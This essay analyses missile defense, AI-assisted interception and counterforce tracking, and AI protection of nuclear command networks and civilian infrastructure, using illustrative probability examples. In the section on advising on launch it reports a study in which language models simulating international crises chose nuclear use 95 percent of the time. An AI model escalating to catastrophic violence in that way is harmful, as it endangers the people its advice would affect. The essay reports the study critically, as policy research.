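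The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* argues that a shield able to stop a small attack would leave the attacker with a choice between doing nothing and launching an attack so large that American retaliation would be almost certain. Even an imperfect shield would have this effect if it made the attacker doubt that a small attack would succeed. The brief also cites the lives that missile defenses saved in the recent war in the Middle East. That comparison is weaker, because a defense that succeeds despite letting a few conventional missiles through would fail if those missiles were nuclear.

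CBO noted that an attacker who expects the shield to stop a small strike may launch a large one instead of giving up. Supporters would answer that very few governments would risk this, which is probably true in peacetime but less certain when a government is losing a war.

This argument supports a defense that can handle perhaps ten or twenty warheads. Such a shield would do little to weaken Russian retaliation, and RAND's modeling in the 1980s likewise suggested that a small defense might not harm stability. But the order calls for defending against any attack by any country, and the Pentagon has not said how large the system will be. *Missile Defense Reimagined*, in an Air Force university journal, examines the program using the ideas of Schelling and other Cold War theorists. It similarly concludes that Golden Dome may offer limited protection against small nuclear powers but could undermine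 mutual vulnerability with large ones unless the United States builds it with restraint.

### Why the shield matters more to China

The Atlantic Council brief gives estimates of 330 land-based and 192 submarine-based long-range missiles for Russia, and 460 land-based missiles for China. Many Russian missiles carry several warheads, while those in China's new silos probably carry one each, so Russia's lead in warheads is probably larger than its lead in missiles.

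China's three new silo fields have 320 silos in all. Suppose the United States fired two warheads at each, and each warhead had a 0.8 chance of destroying its silo, as in the earlier example. About 13 missiles would survive. The planned force of 44 American interceptors, built with North Korea in mind, would be enough to fire at least three at each missile. China would have to rely on its mobile missiles and submarines, or on launching its silo missiles before the American warheads arrived.

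Suppose that 100 Chinese or 500 Russian warheads of all kinds would survive an American first strike. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Assume the United States has the 372 long-range and medium-range ground-based interceptors in CBO's design, each with a 0.7 chance of stopping a warhead, and ignore the satellites and the regional sites. Against Russia, the defense can fire one interceptor at each of 372 warheads, so it stops about 260 and about 240 land. Against China, it can fire three or four at each warhead, and about one lands.

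The same shield would thus leave Russia able to retaliate devastatingly and China almost unable to retaliate. Judged by its effect, it fails the test against China. CBO correctly calls it inadequate against a full-scale attack by either country, but China could launch such an attack only by striking first. The threat to its retaliation gives China reasons to build more warheads and to prepare to launch them earlier, and Lamb and Grego cite reports that it is considering keeping its long-range missiles on higher alert.

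China began building its silo fields several years before Trump's order, so Golden Dome did not cause the recent buildup. But this arithmetic would still give a Chinese planner good reason to continue the buildup.

### Golden Zones

The Atlantic Council has also published a brief on the other side of the debate, *For homeland missile defense, think Golden Zones, not a Golden Dome*, which proposes defending a short list of places instead of the whole country. The list includes early-warning facilities, national leaders and the sites from which they would govern after an attack, and the ports that serve missile submarines. It also includes some refineries, dams and power substations. The brief calls this "preferential" defense because the United States would choose what to protect, but the attacker would know where most of the sites were.

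The plan rules out space-based interceptors, which cannot protect one place without protecting many others. It would also cancel a costly new long-range interceptor but keep the existing limited defense. The United States would say publicly that it relies on deterrence against large attacks.

Golden Zones does well when judged by its effect, because it would help the United States retaliate while Russian and Chinese warheads could still reach nearly every American city apart from Washington. Covering refineries and dams fails if the test is what a defense protects, but protecting a few dozen industrial sites would not save the country from Chinese retaliation.

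The most surprising omission is missile silos, which were the standard example of something stabilizing to defend. The brief's reasons are that defending 450 silos would take an unreasonable number of interceptors and that the United States can rely on launch under attack instead. The first reason is reasonable if the interceptors are expensive, although a defense does not have to cover every silo.

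The second is harder to reconcile with the rest of the plan. One of the plan's main benefits is supposed to be that it gives the president more time to decide in a crisis. Defending leaders and warning radars would help with that, but a president who wanted to save the silo missiles would still have to decide within minutes. Golden Zones makes the most sense for a president who is willing to lose those missiles and retaliate with submarines.

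Guetlein's first stage resembles Golden Zones in giving priority to protecting leaders, but the Pentagon still intends to add a second stage. An opponent who expects the second stage will prepare for it during the first.

### What AI could add to interception

Guetlein has called command and control the program's "secret sauce", and he expects artificial intelligence to help reduce its cost. An Army commander told reporters that Golden Dome should be able to pair any sensor with the best-placed interceptor, instead of tying each interceptor to its own radar. The Pentagon has not published results showing how well such software performs. AI could plausibly help recognize warheads among decoys, assign interceptors, and speed up the decision to fire at a missile that is still boosting.

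Recognizing warheads matters because a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path through space. A sensor may still detect small differences in temperature, shape or wobble, and machine learning is good at combining many weak clues. Suppose each surviving warhead in the example above travels with four decoys. If the defense cannot tell them apart, it wastes most of its interceptors. Suppose instead that software correctly identifies 90 percent of the warheads and 90 percent of the decoys:

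| Retaliation after a first strike | Warheads that land with no decoys | With decoys the defense cannot recognize | With decoys and 90-percent-accurate software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 warheads | about 1 | about 48 | about 13 |
| 500 warheads | about 240 | about 448 | about 320 |

Good software would prevent about three-quarters of the damage from the smaller retaliation but less than a third from the larger one, which would widen the gap between China's position and Russia's.

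But the enemy chooses the decoys, and can put each warhead inside a balloon identical to the empty ones, or give decoys small heaters and make them wobble. The United States would have to train the software on guesses about this equipment, and might not be able to test it against the real equipment until a war. A program that is 90 percent accurate in tests could do no better than chance against a disguise missing from its training data. Lair and colleagues conclude that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures.

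Assigning interceptors is a more promising use of AI. If the defense fires two interceptors at every warhead, 372 interceptors can cover 186 warheads, with a 91 percent chance of stopping each. If it fires one, checks the result and fires again only after a miss, the chance of stopping each warhead is the same, but the defense uses an average of 1.3 interceptors per warhead and can cover about 286. This requires fast and accurate tracking, but the software only has to detect whether an interceptor has hit. It also requires time for a second shot, which may be available during the long middle part of a missile's flight but not while its engines burn.

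Lamb and Grego estimate that a space-based defense could not confidently fire until at least 75 seconds after a missile's launch. Interceptors would then have 45 to 75 seconds to reach most current missiles, and 25 seconds to reach a submarine missile that burned for only 100 seconds. By Lair and colleagues' method, a 75-second delay would raise the number of satellites needed to about 51,000 for the Chinese silos and about 44,000 for the four fast-burning North Korean missiles.

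A 2003 American Physical Society study assumed that sensors could not see a missile under cloud cover until it reached about 7 kilometers, which takes 30 to 45 seconds, and that the defense would then need another 15 to 20 seconds to work out where it was going. AI can shorten the second step, but only better sensors can shorten the first.

Lair and colleagues' shortest case, a release within 15 seconds, assumes heavy automation and a breakthrough in sensors. They write that it would leave "functionally no decision time" and that the system might attack a peaceful space launch. If an American satellite destroyed a Russian or Chinese rocket during a crisis, that country's government might reasonably think a first strike had begun.

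### Finding missiles before they fire

Trump's order also calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch. Defense officials call this "left of launch" because it falls to the left of the launch on a timeline. The Atlantic Council's case for Golden Dome lists such methods, including cyberattacks and electronic warfare, as the first element of the shield.

Destroying or disabling a launcher before it fires is damage limitation. It reduces the number of weapons the opponent can deliver, so judged by its effect, it fails the test even if its owner calls it defense. The US government may intend to use this ability only when an enemy attack is certain, but Russia and China can't verify that intention. It would also work in a surprise first strike, probably better, because the opponent's forces would be less ready. Lamb and Grego add that American policy does not exclude using nuclear weapons first,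 which makes the intention harder to believe.

AI could find hidden forces, especially mobile missiles, by searching satellite images, radar data and radio signals much faster than human analysts can. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making retaliatory forces easier to find and destroy.

Tracking becomes more threatening when it is combined with missile defense. If a country has 20 mobile launchers and its opponent has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, the opponent has only about a 12 percent chance of destroying all 20, and on average two survive. Few governments would attack if that meant an 88 percent chance of being hit by at least one nuclear weapon, but they might if they had a defense that could reliably stop a few missiles. Neither the tracking nor the defense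 has to be nearly perfect, so a country that relies on mobile launchers has reason to fear even modest versions of both.

Skeptics reply that hiding is easier than this calculation suggests. A satellite image soon goes out of date because a launcher moving at 60 kilometers per hour could be 30 kilometers away by the time a missile from another continent arrived. An attacker would have to track every launcher continuously and strike them all at nearly the same moment.

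Launchers are also hard to tell from ordinary vehicles because they are so rare. Suppose software recognizes 95 percent of launchers and mistakes one heavy truck in a thousand for a launcher. In a country with 20 launchers and 200,000 heavy trucks, it would flag about 19 launchers and 200 trucks. The country could cheaply make the search harder with dummy launchers, tunnels and false radio signals. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist of RAND argued that AI would help with such deception as well as with the search.

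Submarines are even harder to find, and modern ones are much quieter than those York thought safe in 1971. Software can pick out a faint sound from ocean noise, but only if the sound reaches a sensor. China has fewer missile submarines than Russia or the United States, and they are generally thought to be noisier, so better detection would threaten China's fleet first.

The skeptics are probably right that no government could count on finding all of an opponent's retaliatory forces, which is a good reason to think AI will not soon make a first strike safe. Governments might still act dangerously in a crisis, because a country has to decide how to protect its missiles without knowing how well its opponent can track them. In 2018, Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND concluded that AI could destabilize the nuclear balance even if it worked less well than people feared. A country worried about its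 missiles can put them on higher alert much sooner than it can build quieter submarines or more mobile missiles, which takes years.

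## Using AI to protect nuclear command networks

AI that finds mobile launchers or improves interception tends to weaken an opponent's ability to retaliate. AI could also strengthen a country's own ability to retaliate by helping to protect the network that carries its launch orders from intruders, which interceptors can't do.

### A patchwork going digital

The American nuclear command system grew over seven decades without one overall design. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, trace it to 57 radar stations that the United States and Canada built around the Arctic in the 1950s to detect Soviet bombers. It now includes warning satellites and radars, command posts on the ground and in aircraft, and the radio links that reach missile crews, bombers and submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*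 (2025) cited an estimate of 204 separate ground, air and space systems. The 2026 edition cited 250, and it is unclear whether the system grew or the method of counting changed.

All of these parts must meet what planners call the "always/never" requirement. The weapons must always fire when the President orders it, even during an attack, and must never fire otherwise. Measures that help meet one half can make the other harder to meet, since every added check on an order is another way for a genuine order to fail.

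The last major upgrade of the nuclear command network was in the 1980s, and the Pentagon is now replacing much of the old analog equipment with digital networks. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that sustaining and modernizing the system would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. Hays (2026) explains in *On the Precipice* that digital equipment can be faster and more resilient, but it brings cybersecurity and supply-chain problems that the old equipment lacked or had in a different form. Cortino and Murphy add that the new internet-like networks may not have been proven in all the conditions of a nuclear war.

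Other countries face different risks. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that China has a simpler system and little Cold War hardware to replace, so it can adopt new technology quickly. India and Pakistan concentrate command in fewer places, where a single failure could do more damage.

Digital networks have reduced some vulnerabilities and created others. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, in the Texas National Security Review, notes that missile warning once depended on a few satellites, so losing one was serious. There are now many more sensors, and losing one matters less. But their data flows through a few large processing centers, which have become the most valuable targets.

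### How an intrusion could weaken deterrence

Both sides can roughly estimate how many silos would survive an attack because they know a good deal about the number and accuracy of each other's warheads. But an intrusion into a command network is secret, so the two sides may have very different ideas of how well retaliation would work.

Suppose a country would have 100 warheads left after a first strike, and its leaders think an order to fire them has a 95 percent chance of getting through. Their opponent has secretly entered the network and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of blocking the order. The leaders assume their opponent expects about 95 warheads in return, but it expects an average of 10. In a crisis, each government could refuse to back down because it believed its position was stronger.

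When an opponent has secretly broken into a nuclear command network, neither side can easily correct the other's beliefs about whether the network would work. If the opponent revealed the intrusion to win concessions, the owner would search the network and close the gap. The owner can't prove that its network is clean, and may not know whether it is. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), by the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, makes this argument and contrasts nuclear weapons, which deter best when others know about them, with cyber operations, which work only if they stay secret.

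An owner that suspects an intrusion, even wrongly, can also become more dangerous, because it might put its missiles on higher alert, authorize officers in advance to fire, or plan to launch on warning. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* describes false data as more dangerous than a network failure, because operators who discover that some of their information is wrong may stop trusting the rest.

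Some evidence counts against this pessimism. Studies of past cyber operations, war games and survey experiments have generally found that cyber operations do not make crises more violent. An attacker also has good reason to doubt that a secret intrusion will work when needed, since it cannot rehearse on the real network and a routine software update might remove its access. These points make a sudden attack in peacetime very unlikely. They are less reassuring about a government that already expects war, and few if any of the past cases involved an attack on a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

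### Finding flaws and intruders

"AI in nuclear command" covers at least three different jobs that people often discuss as one: securing the networks by finding and fixing software flaws and detecting intruders, interpreting warning data, and advising leaders on whether and how to launch.

Finding flaws is a race between the owner and the intruder. Suppose a network has 20 serious flaws, any one of which would let an intruder in, and an intruder has a 5 percent chance of finding each. The chance that it finds at least one is 64 percent. If the owner uses AI to find and fix 16 of them, this drops to 19 percent. But the intruder may have AI too, which might raise its chance of finding each flaw to 15 percent:

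| Flaws remaining | Chance of a successful intrusion without AI | Chance if the intruder also uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64 percent | 96 percent |
| 10 | 40 percent | 80 percent |
| 4 | 19 percent | 48 percent |

A network owner that fixes 16 flaws is better off than before either side had AI. An owner that fixes only 10 is worse off than before, but still better off than if it had done nothing. Once intruders have AI tools, an owner may need to use them too just to stay as safe as it was.

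Using AI to protect nuclear command networks passes both versions of the test, as silo defense does. It protects command and makes the owner's retaliation more reliable, while leaving the opponent's warheads just as able to reach their targets. Interceptors around a capital pass less clearly because they also protect the city's residents from a nuclear explosion, which better software cannot do.

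The case for software that acts on the network without waiting for a person is less certain. Hays describes a Pentagon research program on autonomous cyber defense and suggests that AI could reroute messages around jamming or an intrusion faster than people could. But he rates automatic rerouting as a medium risk because it could accidentally bypass someone who needs to be involved. A program that wrongly identified a command post as compromised could also cut it off during an attack, which is what an intruder would want. The safest use of AI is to search for flaws before software goes into service, with engineers checking each repair.

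AI tools can also create new weaknesses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that these tools give intruders more to attack, and that large models are so opaque that tampering could go unnoticed. A tool that has examined all of a country's command software would also be an extremely valuable target for theft.

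### Reading warning data

Computers have helped interpret missile warnings since the early 1960s, when the first purpose-built warning radars automatically filtered out clutter. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes existing systems as semi-automated and expects AI to change how they process, verify and present information. Better software might distinguish real launches from space debris and reflected sunlight. Hays thinks clearer data could give leaders more time to confer, which is valuable when an intercontinental attack leaves them 15 to 30 minutes.

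Past false alarms show why the software needs independent checks. In 1979 a training tape at the North American air defense command caused a false warning of a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more. The United States requires confirmation from two sources that work on different physical principles, such as satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile.

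AI could weaken this safeguard by combining the sources too early. Suppose satellites and radars each produce a serious false alarm one day in a thousand, for unrelated reasons. Both would do so on the same day about once in a million days, or every 2,700 years. If a single AI program interprets both sets of data and misreads both on one day in 10,000, a confirmed false alarm would happen about every 27 years. Separate programs would preserve more of the sources' independence, though not all of it if the programs had similar training.

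Training an AI program to recognize a nuclear missile attack is difficult because no country has ever suffered one. The program would have to learn from tests, satellite launches and simulations. A real attack might look different from these, and an enemy would try to make it so.

A person who reviews the program's conclusion may miss its mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, which is likely to be worse under stress. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the bias may fade as people gain experience with AI. That is plausible for systems people use every day, but officers who watch for nuclear attacks will get their experience from drills and false alarms.

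People acting in haste can also misjudge a situation when the machine is right. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, which had the highly automated Aegis air defense system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending toward them. Hays uses the case to warn against decisions made too quickly for real deliberation.

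Judged by its effect, accurate warning passes the test, because it helps a country protect its forces without stopping any of its opponent's. But the test assumes that a defense works as intended. If a silo defense fails, the country loses some missiles, whereas a false alarm from a warning program might lead it to start a nuclear war.

The danger increases if software tries to predict launches. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that such predictions could lead a government to attack an opponent's missiles on the ground, even if a person approves every step. Like other "left of launch" methods, software built for such attacks fails the test of stabilizing defense even if its predictions are accurate.

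### Advising on launch

Software that advises leaders might compare possible responses, predict the opponent's reaction, or update the list of targets. These tasks have little to do with protecting the command system, and some would be just as useful for a first strike. For example, quickly assigning weapons to newly located mobile launchers makes the opponent's retaliatory forces less secure.

Language models have not shown good judgment in this role. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports a King's College London study in which models simulating international crises turned to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. The stakes were not real, and a model's behavior may depend heavily on how the researchers described its role. The result therefore does not predict what a government would do with AI advice, but it is a strong reason not to treat the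 models as a guide to how real leaders behave.

This weakens a proposal by Peters (2026) in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. He would keep people in charge of launch decisions but use language models to help the Pentagon understand how crises escalate. Models might still be useful for suggesting possibilities that planners had overlooked, as long as nobody treated those possibilities as forecasts.

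John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries more about leaders getting advice without knowing it came from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he describes how a language model might help write an intelligence assessment that then shapes the options a President sees. At a minimum, he wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Disclosure would take little effort, but an analyst several steps away from the President may not realize that an assessment will be used in nuclear planning.

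Some governments may also see an advantage in giving AI more than an advisory role. The Bulgarian news summary *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни* (Fakti.bg) describes an experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz with over 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In the experiment's scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. When an automated system rather than people would carry out the threat, members of the public were over 13 percent more likely to believe it, and the politicians were about 9 percent more likely to favor backing down. Most people's views did not change, but even a modest effect gives a government a reason to automate its threats or pretend that it has.

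### What governments have promised

American policy keeps people in control of nuclear use, but official statements differ in how much else they cover. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Pentagon promised to keep a person involved in every action "critical to informing and executing" a President's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. That wording covers warning and advice as well as the launch. *Nuclear command and control*, an online encyclopedia entry, quotes a narrower statement that a senior defense official gave The Washington Post in February 2026. The official promised human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons and said the department was not considering any policy of handing those decisions to AI. The official may not have meant to narrow the policy, but the newer wording would allow much more automation before the decision.

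Congress declared in its defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action to carry out a President's order. Congress also requires a yearly assessment of how well the command system would withstand cyberattacks, and has ordered an independent "failsafe" review of the risk of unauthorized or mistaken use.

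Experts disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command systems. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI would speed up human decision-making. Saltini and colleagues expected to see AI mainly in warning and decision support, and thought work on this had probably begun. Shanahan wrote later that year that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command system. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI, since the Federation of American Scientists reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms.

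In June 2026, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Their example of continuing progress was the use of AI in the cybersecurity of nuclear command, which is the use that does best under the test of stabilizing defense.

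In November 2024 President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in Lima, Peru, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp called this a valuable first step. The understanding is not binding, does not cover warning data or advice, and includes no way to check compliance. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council staff, and a former State Department colleague describe it as only a starting point. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle into operational safeguards.

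The understanding prohibits something neither government seems to want, so it was easy to accept. A rule requiring two independent sources to confirm an attack, with separate software for each, would do more to prevent an accidental war, but compliance would be nearly impossible to verify.

### Shared networks

The favorable verdict on protecting command software rests on the assumption that the software serves nuclear retaliation, but Saltini and colleagues note that most of the American nuclear command system serves conventional forces too. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this mixing "entanglement". He argues that in a conventional war between the United States and China or Russia, each side would have strong reasons to attack the satellites and communications that serve both kinds of forces, to hamper the other's conventional forces. Such attacks could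 badly damage the other side's nuclear command, and the victim might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

Protecting a shared network protects more than retaliation. The same satellites may direct conventional weapons that can destroy missile launchers, and some of the radars that warn of an attack also support missile defense. Securing those radars would make a nationwide defense more reliable, which could weaken Chinese retaliation. Each part of the network therefore has to be judged separately. A radio link to submarines clearly passes the test by effect, but a radar that also guides interceptors might not.

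On the other hand, better protection reduces the danger that Acton describes. A country has less reason to think it is about to lose its ability to retaliate if the nuclear part of its shared network keeps working during a conventional war.

But detecting intruders can make a crisis more dangerous. If new software finds an opponent's code in a network that carries both conventional and nuclear messages, the owner could easily take it as preparation for a first strike, even though the code may have been there for years and only for spying. Looking for intruders is much safer in peacetime, when there is time to investigate.

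Using separate networks for nuclear and conventional forces would avoid some of these problems. But *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that a separate nuclear network with a few large hubs is the type of network most likely to encourage a deliberate attack, because the attacker knows exactly what it is hitting. A separate network with many small parts would be the most resilient, but also the most expensive and least efficient.

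### First strikes and invisible repairs

Like a defended capital, secure command would also help a country that wanted to strike first, but mainly after its surprise attack. Secure networks also help leaders stop a war, because a government that has lost contact with its forces can't carry out a ceasefire. Cotton summarized the purpose of the command system as knowing when to shoot, knowing that the order is authentic, and knowing "when to stop".

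The harder problem, given Jervis's point about recognizable defenses, is that outsiders can't see the repairs. An opponent can use satellites to count the interceptors around a silo field, but can't count repaired flaws. A country might therefore greatly improve its network without deterring an intruder who still believes the old access works.

The opponent also can't tell whether a team searching for flaws in its own country's software is looking for flaws in other countries' software too, because both tasks take the same skills and some of the commercial components are the same. A team that finds a serious flaw in a widely used component has to choose between telling the manufacturer, which would also protect its opponents, and keeping the flaw secret for its own use.

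A country can reveal that it searches its networks regularly without revealing what it finds. The yearly assessments and the failsafe review do this to some extent, and an opponent that knows about them has good reason to doubt that an old intrusion will keep working. Visibility also matters less for software than for interceptors, because software repairs carry no danger of breakout, in which a limited defense grows into a shield over the whole country. The lack of visibility makes this kind of defense less useful as a deterrent, but it doesn't make it more threatening.

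### Why an opponent's command should be secure

Schelling's argument about safe Soviet submarines also applies to command networks. If Chinese leaders trust their network, they can wait to find out whether a warning is real. If they think the United States has broken into it, they may let officers fire without further orders, or they may launch at the first sign of an attack, and the missiles would be aimed at Americans. The United States and China therefore each benefit when the other's nuclear command is secure.

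North Korea is the hardest case. A 2022 North Korean law threatens a preemptive nuclear strike if leaders judge that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming, and *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* suggests that it would take little to make such a country use its weapons first. American officials might still want to be able to block a North Korean launch. That ability could save a city if it worked, but North Korea might launch sooner if it suspected the ability existed.

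Governments have other reasons to keep intruding. Spying on an opponent's command can reassure a government that the opponent is not preparing to attack. A promise to stay out of nuclear networks would also be hard to define when those networks carry conventional messages too. AI that detects intruders would make such a promise somewhat easier to check, because each side would be more likely to catch the other breaking it. A first agreement could be limited to networks used only for nuclear command, such as the systems that authenticate launch orders.

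The Cold War offers a precedent for going further and helping an opponent. In June 1962 President Kennedy approved permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code, for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, discussed American safeguards in a public speech at the University of Michigan. Historians think he did so partly because he hoped the Soviet Union would copy them. The Soviet Union built its own locks, though it isn't clear how much the American example influenced them.

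Sharing the idea of a lock was easier than helping with command software would be. A lock keeps a weapon from firing without permission, so Soviet locks did not put the United States at a disadvantage. Stronger Soviet command networks would have taken away whatever chance it had of disrupting Soviet retaliation. The idea of a lock also reveals little about the weaknesses of one's own weapons, while a list of flaws found in command software could reveal a great deal.

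The country receiving help may not trust it either. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to secure its nuclear weapons, but reportedly not locks for the weapons themselves. American officials worried about the legal limits on sharing nuclear weapons technology, and Pakistani officials worried that American devices might let Washington disable their weapons. China would have the same worry if an American program offered to inspect its command software.

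Methods that each country can apply alone are easier to share. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to review its own systems with AI in mind. Governments could compare how they organize such reviews, or how they keep their warning sources independent, without showing one another any software. They could also report flaws in common commercial components to the manufacturers, which would make both their own and their opponents' networks safer.

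## Using AI to protect civilian infrastructure

Some of the commercial software in nuclear command networks also runs power grids, hospitals, water utilities and banks, and AI tools that find flaws in one of these systems can find them in the others. Making civilian infrastructure harder to attack, or "hardening" it, protects the population, so it is destabilizing under the test by target, like the city defenses that McNamara opposed. It usually passes the test by effect, because repairing software does not stop warheads.

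The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 pairs the missile shield with hardening infrastructure against cyberattack. The two measures have similar aims but very different effects on an opponent's ability to retaliate.

### A hardened power grid in a crisis

A cyberattack on a power grid could do lasting damage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how hackers could force digital thermostats to switch on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers. Replacing a transformer can take years.

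Suppose two nuclear powers, A and B, are close to war over an island. B has 400 warheads that can reach A, and 100 of them would survive a first strike. B's hackers have entered A's power grid and have a 60 percent chance of causing a blackout that lasts for weeks. A can harden the grid, which cuts that chance to 10 percent, or build 300 interceptors that each have a 70 percent chance of stopping a warhead.

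| A's defense | Chance that B can cause a long blackout | Warheads that land on A if B strikes first | Warheads that land on A if A strikes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 percent | 400 | 100 |
| Hardened grid | 10 percent | 400 | 100 |
| Interceptors | 60 percent | 190 | about 3 |

The interceptors let A escape almost all retaliation by striking first. The hardened grid does not, so B has no new reason to fear a first strike and no need for more warheads.

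Hardening the grid can also make the crisis safer. B could lose its access to the grid at any time, just as it could lose access to a command network. It therefore has a reason to use that access early, like the owner of Schelling's 2,000 vulnerable bombers. If B caused a blackout, A's leaders might lose some of their communications and suspect that a nuclear attack had begun. A grid that B can't easily disrupt removes much of this danger.

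Some grid protections reduce the damage from nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electrical equipment over a huge area, and shielding or spare transformers would help a country recover. These protections have little effect on deterrence, because warheads aimed at cities would kill millions of people even if the power stayed on elsewhere.

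### Volt Typhoon as a possible deterrent

Protecting civilian infrastructure is less clearly stabilizing if an opponent uses the threat of blackouts as a deterrent in its own right. The best evidence that one might is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that has been breaking into American infrastructure since mid-2021, according to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026).

The NSA, the American electronic intelligence agency, said in a joint statement with other agencies that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transportation and water organizations, and had stayed inside some of them for years (NSA, 2024). They believed it was preparing to attack operational technology, the equipment that controls machinery such as pumps and circuit breakers, if a major crisis or conflict broke out. CISA, the US agency responsible for infrastructure security,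 reported victims as far away as Guam, where the United States has large military bases.

At a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials reportedly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Taiwan News quotes a former US official as saying the American delegation took this as "a tacit admission and a warning". According to SecurityWeek, the Americans concluded the intrusions were meant to scare the United States out of getting involved. Both accounts rely on a single Wall Street Journal report that cites unnamed sources. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, quotes the newspaper's caution that the Chinese remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". China has publicly denied responsibility.

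If the Americans in Geneva understood correctly, hardening American ports and power grids would weaken a Chinese deterrent. China might then try harder to get back in, much as McNamara expected the Soviet Union to build more missiles. It appears to have kept trying. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, reports new research that traces a three-year operation against government, defense and infrastructure networks. McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, reports that the hackers hid their latest work by sending each intrusion through up to six virtual networks and hijacked devices such as routers, never using the same path twice.

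This secrecy casts some doubt on the idea that China wants to deter, and suggests the hackers may be planning to use their access. China could want both, since a missile submarine deters even though its enemies don't know where it is, as long as they know it exists. But access to a network is a less durable threat than a hidden submarine, which remains dangerous for years, because hackers can lose their access overnight.

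A blackout may also be a poor way to punish a country. *Staring Down the Digital Fulda Gap* (2021) argues that it is not clear attacks on general infrastructure have the high payoff an adversary wants. No adversary can attack all 16 sectors that the United States calls critical, so it has to choose targets that serve its strategy. Volt Typhoon seems to have done so. Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia, and American officials also worry that it could close ports and slow a military response. If that is the main purpose, China is preparing to delay American forces on their way to Taiwan, and hardening the ports does more to protect those forces than to protect civilians.

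Many intrusions into infrastructure have nothing to do with deterrence. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* describes a different Chinese group that had targeted utilities, hospitals and banks for espionage since 2018. Spies and criminals are responsible for most of the attacks a hospital has to worry about, and keeping them out does not deprive any state of a deterrent.

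China's nuclear force can already do far more damage than its cyber threat to American infrastructure. Losing the cyber threat would matter more to China if its nuclear force were in doubt. In the example above, if A had both interceptors and a hardened grid, it could strike first and expect about 3 warheads and a 10 percent chance of a blackout in return. A cyber threat to the grid would be one of B's few remaining ways to make A hesitate, and hardening would remove it. The National Defense Strategy's combination of shield and hardening could therefore worry China more than hardening alone. If China lost its cyber threat, it might also rely more on nuclear threats, which would be worse for both countries.

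### Whether a safer country takes more risks

A government that fears blackouts less may be more willing to fight. Suppose A values defending the island at 10, after allowing for the risk of nuclear war, and a long blackout would cost it 20. If the chance of a blackout is 60 percent, the expected cost is 12 and A stays out. If hardening the grid cuts the expected cost to 2, A intervenes. If intervention has a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, hardening seems to have raised the risk of nuclear war from zero to 1 percent.

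But B can work this out too. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of invading if it expects A to stay out and a 5 percent chance if it expects A to intervene. If B expects intervention, the risk of nuclear war is 5 percent of 1 percent, or one in 2,000, and an invasion is a quarter as likely as before. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad an invasion would be compared with a nuclear war, and on whether B understands that A has changed its mind. The danger is greatest if A hardens its grid secretly and B invades because it still expects A to stay out.

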